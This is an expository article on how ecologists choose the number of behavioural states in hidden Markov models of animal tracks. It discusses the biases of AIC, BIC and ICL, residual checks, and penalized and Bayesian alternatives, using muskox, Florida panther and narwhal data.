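In the scenario with typical stay lengths, extra states can instead help the model roughly match how long stays last. In an ordinary HMM, the most likely stay is a single time step. But if a state has two copies and the animal must pass through both, a one-step stay is impossible and stays of two or three steps become the most common. In the three-state fits to these data, two of the states were nearly identical, with average step lengths of 0.54 and 0.47.

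With correlated observations, AIC selected five states in 72% of runs. Five was the maximum allowed, so AIC might have selected even more without that limit.

Pohle and colleagues write that AIC and BIC mostly overestimated the number of states in all seven scenarios. Their table has one exception for BIC, which chose the right number in 79% of runs when individuals differed. But those differences were fairly mild. Each data set combined ten animals, and nearly all would have had an average fast step between 3 and 5.4 units.

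The paper acknowledges that all these percentages depend on how badly each assumption was violated. A real track may violate each one less severely, but it will usually violate several at once. The paper cites a study of diving blue whales that did not check every assumption but still found strong differences between individuals and two smaller departures from the model.

### How one distribution becomes two states

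Movement models usually describe step lengths with a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive numbers. In the heavy-tailed scenario, the fast state's true distribution had a longer tail than any gamma curve of that general shape. A single curve covering both the ordinary fast steps and the very long ones fits neither well, which is why every BIC run produced a third state.

Two gamma curves can do much better. Suppose that 80% of fast steps come from a curve for ordinary steps and 20% from a curve for very long ones, with a fresh random draw at each step. The animal still has one fast state, whose emission distribution is now a mixture. But we can write down the same model with the two curves as separate states, fast A and fast B. Since the animal stays fast with probability 0.9, it moves to fast A with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and to fast B with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18.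 Filling in the other entries the same way gives this transition matrix:

| From | To slow | To fast A | To fast B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Fast A | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Fast B | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.18 |

This is an ordinary three-state HMM, and it gives every possible track the same probability as the two-state model with the mixture, so no amount of data could distinguish them. An analyst who fits only plain gamma models will get a far better fit with three states than with two, and might call fast B "fleeing".

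The rows for fast A and fast B in the matrix are identical, so knowing which of the two states the animal is in doesn't help predict what it will do next. Fast B also lasts only 1.2 steps on average, whereas a real mode would normally last longer. In a fitted model the rows would be only roughly equal, but similar rows and very short stays are still good reasons to suspect that two states are not separate modes.

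BIC could have selected two states if the candidates had included a two-state model with a mixture. The plain two-state model has 6 parameters, the two-state model with a mixture has 9, and the three-state model has 12. With 5,000 observations, each parameter adds about 8.5 points to BIC, so a mixture model that fitted as well as the three-state model would have scored about 26 points better. An information criterion can only rank fitted models, and people vary the number of states much more often than the shape of the distributions. Pohle and colleagues mention a study of eagles that did use a mixture, which in effect merged two low-activity states into one.

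### One muskox, two to five states

The real track comes from an adult female muskox in east Greenland that wore a GPS collar for nearly three years. It has 25,103 hourly positions, about 1% of them missing. Pohle and colleagues expected the animal to rest (which includes chewing the cud), feed and move, and they thought three or four states most reasonable biologically. They then converted the positions to step lengths and turning angles and fitted models with two to five states, each from 50 random starting points.

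The two-state model gave the familiar split between short, twisting steps and long, direct ones. In the three-state model, one state had almost no movement, which fits resting. Another had steps averaging 59 meters an hour with many turns, which suggests feeding, and the last had fairly straight steps averaging 286 meters, which suggests travel.

The four-state model can be understood as the two-state model with each state split in two. Splitting the less active state into resting and feeding makes sense, but splitting the more active one into "moving" and "long-distance traveling" is harder to justify. The long-distance state covered only about 6% of the hours. A muskox might run far after a predator disturbs it, but the authors thought this unlikely in that part of Greenland.

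In the five-state model, two states had hardly any movement, averaging 3.4 and 10.8 meters an hour. The collar's expected error was about 10 meters, so these two states could differ only because the GPS was more accurate at some times than at others.

| States | Parameters | AIC | BIC | ICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 350,199 | 350,297 | 354,829 |
| 3 | 21 | 345,285 | 345,456 | 351,545 |
| 4 | 32 | 343,405 | 343,665 | 350,160 |
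| 5 | 45 | 342,782 | 343,147 | 351,248 |

Among the models first compared, the five-state model had the best AIC and BIC, and its states include the one that may be GPS error. When the comparison was extended to nine states, the nine-state model had the best AIC and BIC.

The record is so long that BIC's heavier penalty doesn't prevent this. Going from four states to five lowers −2 log L by about 649 points, while the 13 extra parameters add a penalty of about 132. Over 25,103 hours, the fifth state makes each observation only 1.3% more probable on average. If a mismatch between the model and the animal persists throughout the track, the gain from adding a state to absorb it grows in proportion to the track's length, while BIC's penalty grows only with the logarithm of the length. With a tenth of the data, the gain would have been about 65 points and the penalty about 102, so four states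 would have had a lower BIC than five. A longer track of the same muskox therefore tends to lead to more states being selected, even though the muskox has no more behaviors.

The four-state model had the best ICL. The gap between ICL and BIC measures how uncertain the decoding is. It grows by about 400 points from three states to four and by about 1,600 from four to five. We would expect the larger second increase if the fifth state overlaps heavily with another.

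### Checking the residuals

An information criterion shows that a larger model fits better, but not where. To see where, Pohle and colleagues used pseudo-residuals. For each hour, the analyst calculates where the observed step falls in the range of steps predicted by the fitted model, then converts that position to a score on a standard bell curve. A step longer than 97.5% of those predicted for that hour would score 1.96. If the model is right, the scores follow the bell curve and are unrelated from one hour to the next.

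The two-state model clearly fitted the shortest and longest steps poorly. Models with three or more states fitted the distribution of step lengths reasonably well, which supports adding a third state but gives little reason to add a fourth. In every model, the scores still rose and fell over a 24-hour cycle, because none of the models included time of day. This cycle was weaker with five states than with two, apparently because the additional states absorbed part of the daily rhythm, as in the simulations.

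An analyst who finds such a flaw can repair the model instead of adding states. Koslik (2024), in *Hidden semi-Markov models with inhomogeneous state dwell-time distributions*, did this with 6,825 hourly positions from a muskox, keeping three states. Letting stays in a state have a typical length took three extra parameters and lowered BIC by about 100 points, and letting stay lengths also vary with the time of day lowered it by another 28. So the ordinary HMM had been wrong about how long this muskox rests and feeds. But Koslik didn't refit the repaired model with four or five states, so the analysis doesn't show whether the repair would have stopped BIC from favoring more states. In an older Bayesian study cited by Pohle and colleagues, adding structure to a model shifted the estimated number of states downward, which is indirect evidence that the repair might help.

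Each repair makes the model harder to fit, and Pohle and colleagues consider it generally infeasible to make all of them together. Some may not be worth making. Koslik simulated a million steps from an animal with three states, typical stay lengths and a daily rhythm. The correct model decoded 96.5% of the steps correctly, compared with 95.9% for a model that ignored the rhythm and 95.5% for one that ignored the stay lengths. An ecologist who only wants a map of where muskoxen feed could accept that small loss of accuracy, provided the number of states is right.

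### When ICL fails

ICL's record looks good so far. It chose two states in at least 92% of runs in five of the seven misspecified scenarios, and it avoided the dubious fifth state in the muskox data. But ICL favors well-separated states, which was bound to help in these simulations because the two states had average steps of 0.5 and 4 and were easy to tell apart.

To test ICL under harder conditions, Pohle and colleagues simulated an animal with three overlapping states, whose average step lengths were 0.5, 1.5 and 3. This time the fitted models had the correct form. ICL chose only two states in 64% of the runs, while BIC chose the correct three in 98%. A second version, with overlapping distributions resembling porpoise dive durations, gave nearly the same result (62% and 100%).

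Such overlap is common in nature. A resting animal and a feeding one can both cover very little ground in an hour, and ICL may merge these two real modes because their step lengths are similar. Anyone using ICL has to decide beforehand whether to expect clearly separated behaviors, which is often what the analysis was meant to find out.

### The six-step procedure

Pohle and colleagues conclude that no formula can be relied on to choose the number of states in every application. Others are still working on better ones, and *Improved order selection method for hidden Markov models* (2024) reports that penalties on rare and duplicate states beat AIC and BIC under misspecification. Pohle and colleagues instead propose a procedure in which the criteria are only one source of evidence:

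1. Decide in advance on the smallest and largest plausible number of states, and fit every model in that range. For animal movement they seldom find it useful to go beyond four.
2. Inspect each fitted model, starting with the smallest. Plot its emission distributions and decoded states, and work out what each added state captures.
3. Check the residuals to find out what each model gets wrong, and decide whether the flaw matters for the study.
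4. Look at the criteria to see how much each added state improves the fit. A large improvement usually means that something is wrong with the smaller model, which may or may not be a missing behavior.
5. Choose a number using all of this, together with the aim of the study, expert knowledge and the available computing time.
6. If several models remain about equally suitable, report the results of all of them.

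For the muskox, this led them to accept either three or four states. A model with five or more would fit the data better, but its states would no longer correspond to resting or feeding, so it would be no use for studying what makes a muskox do either.

### Does the analyst just choose the expected answer?

The authors expected three or four states before fitting any models, and they ended with three or four. Expectations influence the range of candidates, the judgment of which states make sense, and the final choice, which makes it hard for an unexpected behavior to be accepted as a state. For example, the long-distance traveling state covered 6% of the hours, and the main argument against it was that muskoxen in that area were unlikely to behave that way. That may well be correct, but the same reasoning would also dismiss a rare behavior that nobody had noticed before.

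Pohle and colleagues accept that choosing the number of states is partly subjective. They argue that any definition of a "true" state depends on the purpose of the study, so a formula only hides the judgment, and an openly explained choice is at least as scientific. This is a persuasive criticism of BIC, since selecting nine states is hardly a neutral finding about muskoxen. Their procedure also uses evidence that doesn't depend on theories about muskox behavior. The residuals counted against a two-state model, and the size of the GPS error is a reason to distrust the fifth state.

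The sixth step is therefore the main protection against analysts choosing the number of states they hoped to find. If they report both the three-state and the four-state results, readers can see which conclusions depend on that choice. But the authors say that movement ecologists hardly ever do this, and later work on muskoxen supports their claim.

Beumer, Pohle and colleagues (2020), in *An application of upscaled optimal foraging theory using hidden Markov modelling*, tracked 19 females from northeast Greenland, with 242,378 hourly positions. The five-state model, the largest they tried, again had the best BIC. They chose three states because that model fit well and was the easiest to interpret biologically, and they put the alternatives in a supplementary file. *Environmental conditions alter behavioural organization and rhythmicity of a large Arctic ruminant* chose three for similar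 reasons. Pohle, Adam and Beumer (2021), in *Flexible estimation of the state dwell-time distribution in hidden semi-Markov models*, adopted the number from the 2020 analysis. Koslik then cited the original 2017 paper, among others, as having concluded that three states describe muskoxen adequately, although that paper had left the choice between three and four open. The accepted number narrowed to three within a few years without any new observation of what the animals were doing.

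The same practice appears in *Vegetation greenness and heat load drive the movements*, a study of another grazing animal. AIC favored four states, again the largest number tried, and the researchers matched the states to behaviors using what they call informed subjective interpretation.

Whether the number of states matters depends on the conclusion. Beumer and colleagues report that muskoxen spent about 19% of their time resting in summer and 43% in winter. A difference that large could well remain with a different number of states. The exact percentages are less certain, because any time assigned to a fourth state has to come from the other three. Reporting the time spent resting under both models would show how much it changes.

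## Florida panthers: daily rhythm mistaken for extra states

Florida panthers, an endangered subspecies of puma, rest for much of the day and are most active around sunset and sunrise. But an HMM with a constant transition matrix gives a resting animal the same chance of getting up at noon as at midnight. In Pohle and colleagues' simulations, a daily rhythm alone made BIC pick three states instead of two in most runs. The panthers are a real example, since researchers analyzed the same tracks first without the time of day and then with it.

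### The original finding

Van de Kerk, Onorato and colleagues (2015), in *Hidden semi-Markov models reveal multiphasic movement of the endangered Florida panther*, modeled the movement of 13 panthers from about 49,500 hourly positions. They fitted models with two to six states to each animal separately, using a type of HMM in which the time spent in a state can have a typical length. For most panthers, BIC supported three or four states. For four of the panthers with larger data sets, BIC was still improving at six states, the largest number tried.

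The researchers interpreted only three states: resting, with short steps that tended to double back; moderately active, with intermediate steps in all directions; and traveling, with long, straight steps. They couldn't match the larger models' states to behaviors or find consistent patterns in them across panthers. Nobody had been able to watch the animals while the collars recorded their positions.

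In one of the original study's own checks, tracks simulated from the three-state models reproduced the similarity between steps less than ten hours apart, but not the daily cycle. Li and Bolker (2017), in *Incorporating periodic variability in hidden Markov models for animal movement*, asked whether leaving out this cycle had inflated the number of states. Bolker had also worked on the original study. They used the four panthers with the most data, males 130 and 131 and females 48 and 94, each with between 9,458 and 14,645 positions. For most of the analysis they used ordinary HMMs and step lengths alone.

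The thesis behind that paper, Li (2015), *Incorporating Temporal Heterogeneity in Hidden Markov Models For Animal Movement*, gives the six states that BIC selected for panther 130 when switching was constant. Converted from its logarithmic scale, they are:

| State | Typical step in an hour | Average stay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 m | 1.6 hours |
| 2 | 17 m | 2.3 hours |
| 3 | 52 m | 2.4 hours |
| 4 | 257 m | 1.5 hours |
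| 5 | 871 m | 1.5 hours |
| 6 | 1,862 m | 1.8 hours |

Each state lasts less than two and a half hours on average, which is odd for an animal that spends much of the day lying down. But the three slowest states mostly lead to one another. According to the fitted transition matrix, the panther stays within this group for five to seven hours on average, so the three states look more like parts of one long rest than separate behaviors.

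### Making the switching depend on the time of day

Time of day is a covariate, a recorded circumstance that may explain changes in behavior. To include it, the modeler replaces each constant switching probability with a formula. For a switch from state i to state j at hour t, the sinusoidal version starts with a score that rises and falls once every 24 hours:

η<sub>ij</sub>(t) = b<sub>1</sub> + b<sub>2</sub> cos(2πt/24) + b<sub>3</sub> sin(2πt/24)

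Each pair of states has its own three coefficients. The score can be any number, so a second formula turns it into a probability:

γ<sub>ij</sub>(t) = exp(η<sub>ij</sub>(t)) / (1 + Σ<sub>k=2…N</sub> exp(η<sub>ik</sub>(t))), for j = 2 to N

State 1 gets whatever probability remains. Morales and colleagues' elk model used the same device, with distance to habitat in place of the hour.

Suppose a panther has two states, and its score for switching from resting to active has b<sub>1</sub> = −2, b<sub>2</sub> = 1.5 and b<sub>3</sub> = 0. At midnight the score is −0.5, so the probability of becoming active in the next hour is 0.38. At noon the score is −3.5 and the probability is 0.03.

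A model with constant switching has to use the same probability of leaving rest at both hours. It can fit the data better with two resting states that have the same step lengths, one that the panther rarely leaves and one that it leaves quickly. Decoding then tends to assign the first to the daytime and the second to the night. The extra state looks like a second kind of rest, but it reflects the time of day.

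Li produced surplus states of this kind by simulating two-state animals whose switching probabilities changed every 12 steps. In one simulation, the true averages of the two states were 1 and 2. A three-state model with constant switching probabilities estimated 1.00, 1.99 and 2.01, duplicating the second state. In another, the true averages were 3 and 4.5, and the three-state model estimated 3.13, 3.61 and 4.68. The middle state matched nothing the simulated animal did, but an ecologist could easily have interpreted it as a real behavior.

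Li and Bolker compared the sinusoidal formula with three alternatives. The block version divides the day into three periods (21:00 to 6:00, 7:00 to 16:00 and 17:00 to 20:00) and keeps the switching probabilities constant within each. The quadratic version makes the score a parabola over the day. It has as many coefficients as the sinusoidal version, but its probabilities can jump at midnight. The hourly version has a separate transition matrix for every hour, so it can follow any daily pattern, but with four states it needs 288 parameters for switching alone, compared with 36 in the sinusoidal version. For panther 130's 10,286 observations, those parameters add about 2,660 points to the BIC penalty, compared with about 330 for the sinusoidal version.

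Later work offers a compromise. *Efficient smoothness selection for nonparametric Markov-switching models via quasi restricted maximum likelihood* (2024) models an elephant's day with cyclic splines, which are flexible curves whose ends meet at midnight. *Tensor-product interactions in Markov-switching models* (2025) also lets an elephant's daily rhythm change over the year. This version had the better AIC, but a simpler one that adds separate effects for hour and season had the better BIC.

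### Tests on simulated tracks

Li and Bolker simulated animals that switched between two states. The chance of switching was either constant or dependent on the hour, and the recorded positions had either no GPS error or random errors of a few meters. They generated 100 tracks for each of the four combinations and fitted models with two to four states to every track, with and without the time of day.

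When switching depended on the hour and there was no GPS error, the models that included the hour led BIC to the correct two states in all 100 tracks. With constant switching, BIC chose two in fewer than half. (The paper's text mentions choices of up to five states, but its methods and figure only go up to four.)

This result did not hold when the tracks contained GPS error. Even when the true switching was constant, BIC favored three states about 75% of the time, whether or not the models included the hour. When switching depended on the hour, BIC favored three states for nearly every track with models that included it, and was split evenly between three and four with models that didn't. Accounting for the time of day therefore removed the surplus states caused by the daily rhythm but not those caused by GPS error.

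### The four panthers again

The next table shows the number of states that gave the lowest BIC for panther 130. In the mixture models, the state at each hour does not depend on the state in the hour before.

| Model | Time of day | States chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture | ignored | 3 |
| Mixture | sinusoidal | 6 |
| HMM | ignored | 6 |
| HMM | three blocks | 4 |
| HMM | quadratic | 5 |
| HMM | sinusoidal | 5 |

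The sinusoidal HMM had the best BIC, about 80 points ahead of the quadratic one. Model selection gave the block version the fewest states of any HMM, but it fit only about as well as the HMM that ignored the time of day. The hourly version did worse than even a three-state HMM with constant switching probabilities.

Across all four panthers, the selected HMMs had six, seven or more states without the time of day and four or five with it. This supports the hypothesis, but the effect is modest and depends on other modeling choices. For panther 130, the selected models with constant switching probabilities had between five and seven states, depending on the curve used for step lengths and on whether turning angles were included. With the time of day, they always had five, so in the version that already had five, adding it removed none. Adding the daily rhythm to the simple mixture model doubled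 the number of states from three to six, so a more realistic model does not always need fewer states.

The two females are a bigger exception. For panther 94, an HMM with constant switching had the lowest BIC, and the same was true for panther 48 when the models included turning angles. Li and Bolker attribute this to these cats having the least data, but in their table panther 48 has the most data of the four, and panther 94 has more than panther 131. Sex may be a better explanation. Van de Kerk and colleagues found a very strong daily pattern in males and a much weaker one in females, so including the time of day may not improve the fit for females enough to justify the extra parameters. Choosing a model by BIC would still give six or more states for the females.

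### Checking what the model can reproduce

The six-state model of panther 130 had the best BIC of the HMMs with constant switching probabilities, but the tracks it generates have about the same average step length at every hour of the day.

Li and Bolker found this by comparing the real track with tracks simulated from each fitted model, much as in the elk analysis. They compared the average step length at each hour of the day, which shows whether the model has a daily pattern. They also compared the autocorrelation, which measures how strongly step lengths a given number of hours apart resemble each other. It shows both how behavior persists and how it returns the next day.

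The HMMs with constant switching matched the autocorrelation over the first few hours but not beyond about seven. The mixture with a sinusoidal rhythm matched the daily pattern well but underestimated how much neighboring hours resemble each other. The sinusoidal HMM reproduced both the daily pattern and the resemblance between neighboring hours. The block version matched the daily averages poorly, and the hourly version was best at the early-evening peak but worse at the midday low.

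Like the muskox residuals, these comparisons show what a model is missing, which a BIC score cannot. If the model produces a flat line where the real panther has a peak at dusk, that suggests it is missing the effect of time of day. Here, the real track's strong autocorrelation at 24 hours would have suggested the problem before anyone fitted a model. However, the checks can only find flaws in features that someone thought to compare, and a model that passes them may still have the wrong number of states.

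The simulated states also need to come from the model alone. A common shortcut is to decode the real track and then generate steps from the decoded states. Li tried this with the three-state mixture that ignored the time of day, the worst-fitting type of model in the thesis. The simulated steps had a convincing daily rhythm and realistic autocorrelation, although the model contains neither. Both came from the real track, because decoding assigns slow states to the hours when the panther was slow.

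Researchers can now calculate the daily pattern without simulation. *Inference on the state process of periodically inhomogeneous hidden Markov models* (2023) points out that although the transition matrix changes from hour to hour, the product of the 24 matrices from one noon to the next is the same every day. That product determines the long-run share of noons the animal spends in each state, and the same method works for any other hour.

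### Why more data makes it worse

As with the muskox, the gain in fit from an extra state grows faster with the length of the record than BIC's penalty does. If the state needs q more parameters and raises the log-likelihood by an average of d per observation, then over T observations BIC prefers it when

2dT > q log T

With enough data, BIC selects the extra state however small d is. A fourth state adds nine parameters to a three-state step-length HMM with constant switching probabilities. If it makes each step 0.5% more probable (d = 0.005), then after 1,000 hours the gain is 10 points and the penalty is 62, so BIC selects three states. The gain and penalty are equal at about 8,100 hours, or eleven months of hourly positions. At 50,000 hours the gain is 500 and the penalty is 97, so BIC selects four.

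That last figure is about the size of the combined panther data. When van de Kerk and colleagues pooled all the animals, BIC kept falling as they added states, which they attributed mostly to the larger sample. Pooling also forces different animals to share one set of parameters, so sample size may not be the whole explanation.

Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020) proved the same effect for Bayesian mixtures in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*. If the components have even slightly the wrong shape, then under mild conditions the posterior probability of any particular number of components falls to zero as the data grow. In their simulations, replacing 1% of the data with draws from a differently shaped distribution made the estimated number climb. With measurements from mouse brain cells, the estimate matched the accepted number of cell types at 100 cells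 and kept rising as cells were added. The theorem doesn't cover HMMs or BIC, but the reason is similar, because with enough data any fixed number of wrongly shaped components fits detectably worse than a larger number.

A rare but real behavior also needs a long record to show up, so discarding data is not a solution. Refitting the model to longer and longer parts of a track, as Cai and colleagues did with their cells, would at least show whether the number of states levels off. If it keeps rising, we can learn little about the animal from the latest count.

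### What the time of day did not explain

Even the improved models had four or five states, more than Li and Bolker could interpret. They plotted each state's parameters and where and when it occurred but saw no clear patterns, which they say contributed to their earlier decisions to fall back on three states. They suspect that GPS error caused some of the splitting of short steps into separate states.

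Another assumption of the models is that the hour affects only switching between states. Li argues that panthers move less by day because they are more likely to be resting, which is reasonable, but a traveling panther may also walk more slowly in the heat. If so, step lengths within a state vary with the hour, and an extra state could reflect that variation too.

Many other influences are missing from the analyses. One female, panther 94, had kittens during the study and spent 22% more time resting while caring for them, but neither analysis included this when choosing the number of states. Habitat, season and distance from roads could also matter. The public data contain only step lengths and turning angles, because the locations of an endangered animal are sensitive, so outsiders can't add habitat, though the original team could. A neighboring panther without a collar would not appear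 in anyone's data.

Li and Bolker doubt that adding covariates would ever settle the number of states. They argue that, with enough data, animal behavior can probably be divided into arbitrarily many states, and that it may be more sensible to choose the number beforehand. Bouderbala, Nicosia and Fortin (2026) take a similar approach in *Behavioural state inference from movement and environmental data*. They start from a few biologically motivated hypotheses about the states, require the states to differ clearly in movement, and check whether the chosen model is adequate. This avoids an endless search for more states, but a behavior missing from all the hypotheses can show up only as a failed check.

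## Narwhal: removing rare and duplicate states

Another option is to keep an imperfect model and penalize surplus states. In *Improved order selection method for hidden Markov models*, Dupont, Marcoux and colleagues start with more states than they expect to need and estimate the number while fitting the model. They tested the method on narwhals, Arctic whales that ecologists can rarely watch.

The idea predates the narwhal study. Chen and Khalili proposed it for mixture models in 2008, and Hung and colleagues adapted it in 2013 to HMMs with constant switching probabilities. Dupont and colleagues extended it to HMMs whose switching probabilities depend on covariates.

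### Rare states and duplicate states

The method targets two kinds of states that overfitting produces. Rare states are ones the animal almost never occupies. In Pohle and colleagues' outlier simulation, the extra state mainly fit 25 bad positions out of 5,000, an occupancy of about 0.005. Duplicate states have nearly the same emission distributions, as in their simulation where stays in a state had a typical length.

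The method penalizes both rarity and similarity, because a rarity penalty alone would miss those duplicates when each copy takes up a large share of the track. The rarity penalty is still needed for outlier states, since their steps are nothing like those of other states and a similarity penalty alone could miss them.

### The penalized likelihood

Dupont and colleagues number the states in order of average step length and look for the parameter values that maximize

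log L + C × Σ<sub>j=1…N</sub> log π<sub>j</sub> − Σ<sub>j=1…N−1</sub> p<sub>λ</sub>(μ<sub>j+1</sub> − μ<sub>j</sub>)

L is the ordinary likelihood. The occupancy π<sub>j</sub> is the long-run share of time spent in state j, and μ<sub>j</sub> is that state's average step. The constants C and λ set the strength of the two penalties. If switching depends on covariates, there is no fixed long-run share, so the method averages the estimated probability of each state over the whole track.

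The middle term is the occupancy penalty. The logarithm of 0.25 is about −1.4 and that of 0.005 is about −5.3. So with C = 5, the highest value tried in the simulations, the penalty subtracts 6.9 from the log-likelihood for a state with an occupancy of 0.25 and 26.5 for one with an occupancy of 0.005.

This penalty pushes a rare state to take up more of the track, but it can't delete the state, because the logarithm falls without limit as the occupancy approaches zero. Suppose an animal has three equally common modes and the model has four states. The surplus state could have an occupancy of 0.005, with the other three sharing the rest equally, and the four logarithms would add up to −8.6. Or it could become a copy of another state and take half of that state's time, for a total of −5.8. If the rare state explains nothing in the data, both versions fit equally well, and the copy has the smaller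 penalty.

The last term then merges the copies. Its function p<sub>λ</sub>, known as SCAD (smoothly clipped absolute deviation), comes from research on choosing variables for regression models. *Simultaneous sparse model selection and coefficient estimation for heavy-tailed autoregressive processes* (2011) gives the formula in full. With λ = 1 and the usual setting for its shape, a difference of 0.5 between neighboring averages costs 0.5, a difference of 1 costs 1 and a difference of 2 costs 1.8. From 3.7 upwards the cost stays at 2.35, however far apart the states are. (The narwhal method also multiplies these costs by a scaling factor.)

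Fan and Lv (2009), in *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space*, explain that the penalty's sharp corner at zero lets the fit set small differences to exactly zero, while its flat part leaves large differences unchanged. In the simplest case, with λ = 1, a measured difference of 0.8 becomes 0 and a measured difference of 5 stays at 5. A penalty that rose in a straight line would also turn 0.8 into 0, but it would shrink 5 to 4. In an animal track, this shrinkage would make resting and traveling look more alike than they are.

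The estimated number of states is the number of distinct averages left at the end.

### What a merged state still does

Merging gives two states the same average, but each keeps its own transition probabilities and can keep its own spread. The surplus component therefore stays in the model and can still absorb structure that the model otherwise misses, though it no longer counts as a separate state. Dupont and colleagues say this is why their method works well when the model of switching is wrong, and they warn users not to overlook differences in how merged states switch.

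It may also be how the method deals with outliers. The occupancy penalty is probably too weak to do so alone. Spread over 25 outliers, 26.5 points is about one point each, and a separate state can easily gain more than that for a position far outside every other state's range. But a component with an ordinary average and a very wide spread could cover the outliers and still count as part of another state.

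The analyst also has to choose C and λ. Dupont and colleagues try random pairs and keep the one with the lowest Narwhal Information Criterion, which is BIC with only the distinct states' parameters counted. With two parameters for each state's step lengths, four components merged into three states count as 12 parameters, while four separate states count as 20. At 5,000 observations, merging therefore lowers the penalty by about 68 points, which is a large reduction given that the merged components keep some of their flexibility. Dupont and colleagues concede that the criterion could share BIC's dependence on sample size, but they expect the two penalties to reduce the problem.

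### Tests on simulated animals

The simulated animals had three states, with average step lengths of 1, 3 and 5.5, and stayed in the same state from one step to the next with probability 0.8. Pohle and colleagues had found that ICL does badly with overlapping states like these. Dupont and colleagues simulated 100 data sets for each combination of six scenarios and two sample sizes, and allowed two to four states. They fitted every model with and without the hour of the day as a covariate.

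Each cell gives the percentage of data sets in which the method chose the correct three states, first with 5,000 observations per track and then with 12,000.

| Scenario | BIC | BIC with hour | Penalized | Penalized with hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing left out | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Outliers | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Individuals switch differently | 16 / 2 | 52 / 11 | 99 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
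| Individuals differ in step length | 55 / 20 | 87 / 43 | 69 / 23 | 71 / 67 |
| Correlated steps within a state | 1 / 0 | 100 / 47 | 76 / 21 | 99 / 85 |
| Switching depends on the hour | 100 / 100 | 97 / 0 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 96 |

AIC was right in at most 30% of data sets in all but one setting. The penalized method with the hour was right in at least 85% of data sets in ten of its twelve settings, a clear improvement on BIC.

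The method does poorly when emission distributions differ between individuals. In the scenario that tested this, each animal had its own average step in the fastest state. At the larger sample size, the method found three states in only 23% of data sets without the hour and 67% with it, because the merging penalty is designed not to merge states that differ greatly. More data made the result worse, as it does for BIC. Dupont and colleagues suggest fitting a separate model to each animal, but then someone has to match the states between animals, as with the elk.

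The hour affected behavior only in the last scenario, where its true effect was a smooth daily wave, but the fitted models used a straight line from the start of the day to its end. At 12,000 observations, BIC was right every time without the hour and never with it, so a covariate with the wrong shape can be worse than none. In the other scenarios, including the hour often helped BIC even though it was irrelevant. The paper attributes this to the extra parameters, which make BIC's penalty heavier. BIC's perfect score for correlated steps at the smaller sample size with the hour included therefore doesn't mean that the hour made the model more realistic.

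None of these methods ever chose two states, so the simulations mostly measure how well each avoids adding a fourth state, the maximum allowed, to the true three. The simulations are a poor test of whether the method removes real states. The occupancy penalty is just as heavy for a rare state that is real as for a spurious one, but in the baseline model each true state takes up a third of the time. The paper also doesn't test emission distributions of the wrong shape. In the muskox example, where one fast mode was split into "fast A" and "fast B", the two parts had quite different average steps, so the merging penalty might well not have merged them.

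### Eight narwhals

Dupont and colleagues used two months of hourly GPS positions from eight narwhals tagged in the summer of 2017 in Tremblay Sound, off Baffin Island in Arctic Canada. They split the tracks wherever more than 12 hours of data were missing and converted the positions to step lengths and turning angles. The merging penalty compared states on both measures. The researchers expected no more than four states but allowed eight, and tested distance to shore as a covariate.

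The penalized method chose two states, both with and without distance to shore. BIC chose five and AIC chose eight, the most allowed.

In one of the two states, the narwhals moved slowly and with little consistency in direction. Dupont and colleagues interpret this as searching within a small area, though they say it could include foraging, resting and socializing. In the other state, the narwhals moved fast and directly, which Dupont and colleagues interpret as transit. The average probability of staying in the same state from one hour to the next was 0.88 for the slow state and 0.81 for the fast one, which would correspond to stays of about eight and five hours. Far from shore, the narwhals spent more time in the slow state.

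### Is two the right number?

The best evidence against the larger model is its unstable states. Two of the five states BIC selected had persistence probabilities of only 0.17 and 0.25, so a typical stay lasted little more than an hour. The step-length distributions overlapped, and only one state was clearly transit. As with the muskox, the short stays suggest that the model split one mode into several states. But real behavior that lasts less than an hour would look just as unstable in hourly data.

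Even if five states are too many, two aren't necessarily better than three. A model with separate states for resting, foraging and transit might also be stable, and it would be more useful for learning where narwhals feed. Researchers can't use the slow state in the two-state model for this, because it may combine several behaviors.

Dupont and colleagues call the agreement between their two versions strong evidence for two states, but both versions use the same tracks, kind of penalties and tuning criterion, so they could easily be wrong together. In the simulations with individual differences in step length, both often chose four states instead of the correct three. Because those errors were all overestimates, two is less likely to be too high, but it could still be too low.

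The result also agrees with what ecologists expect. Models with one resident state and one transit state are very common, and the paper cites *A hidden Markov movement model for rapidly identifying behavioral states* (Whoriskey, Auger-Méthé and colleagues, 2017) as support. But researchers usually fix the number of states in advance, so the popularity of two-state models is largely a convention and is weak evidence of how many modes a narwhal has.

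The narwhals tended to move slowly offshore and fast near the coast. They feed on deep-water prey, which could explain the slow movement, and the fast movement could be a response to killer whales. Both explanations are plausible and support distinguishing slow from fast movement, but neither is evidence against dividing the slow state further.

Independent confirmation would require data that was not used to fit the model. *Inferring behavioural states from tracking data with hidden Markov models* (Larue, Farr and colleagues, 2026) compared the inferred states of caribou with video from cameras on their collars. Dives and sounds could serve the same purpose for whales. *Hidden Markov models reveal complexity in the diving behaviour*, a study of short-finned pilot whales, fitted its model to the duration and depth of each dive and the number of buzzes, the rapid clicks that toothed whales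 make as they close in on prey. If researchers instead kept similar recordings of narwhals out of the model, they could use them to check whether the slow state contains both feeding and rest.

### Priors that keep states apart

A Bayesian analyst can discourage duplicate states through the prior. Rotous and colleagues treat the number of states as unknown and estimate a probability for each number, using a sampler that can split, combine, add or remove states. Their "repulsive" prior multiplies the prior probability of a model by a small factor for every pair of states whose averages are closer than a set distance.

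They applied the repulsive prior to the same muskox track that Pohle and colleagues had analyzed. Any two states whose average steps differed by less than 98 meters an hour incurred a penalty of 627 points of log-likelihood. That number is 2.5% of the number of observations, the smallest size they considered acceptable for a state. With this prior, the most probable number of states was four (48%), followed by five (30%) and three (21%). Without the repulsion, it was seven, and some of the states overlapped almost completely or hardly ever occurred.

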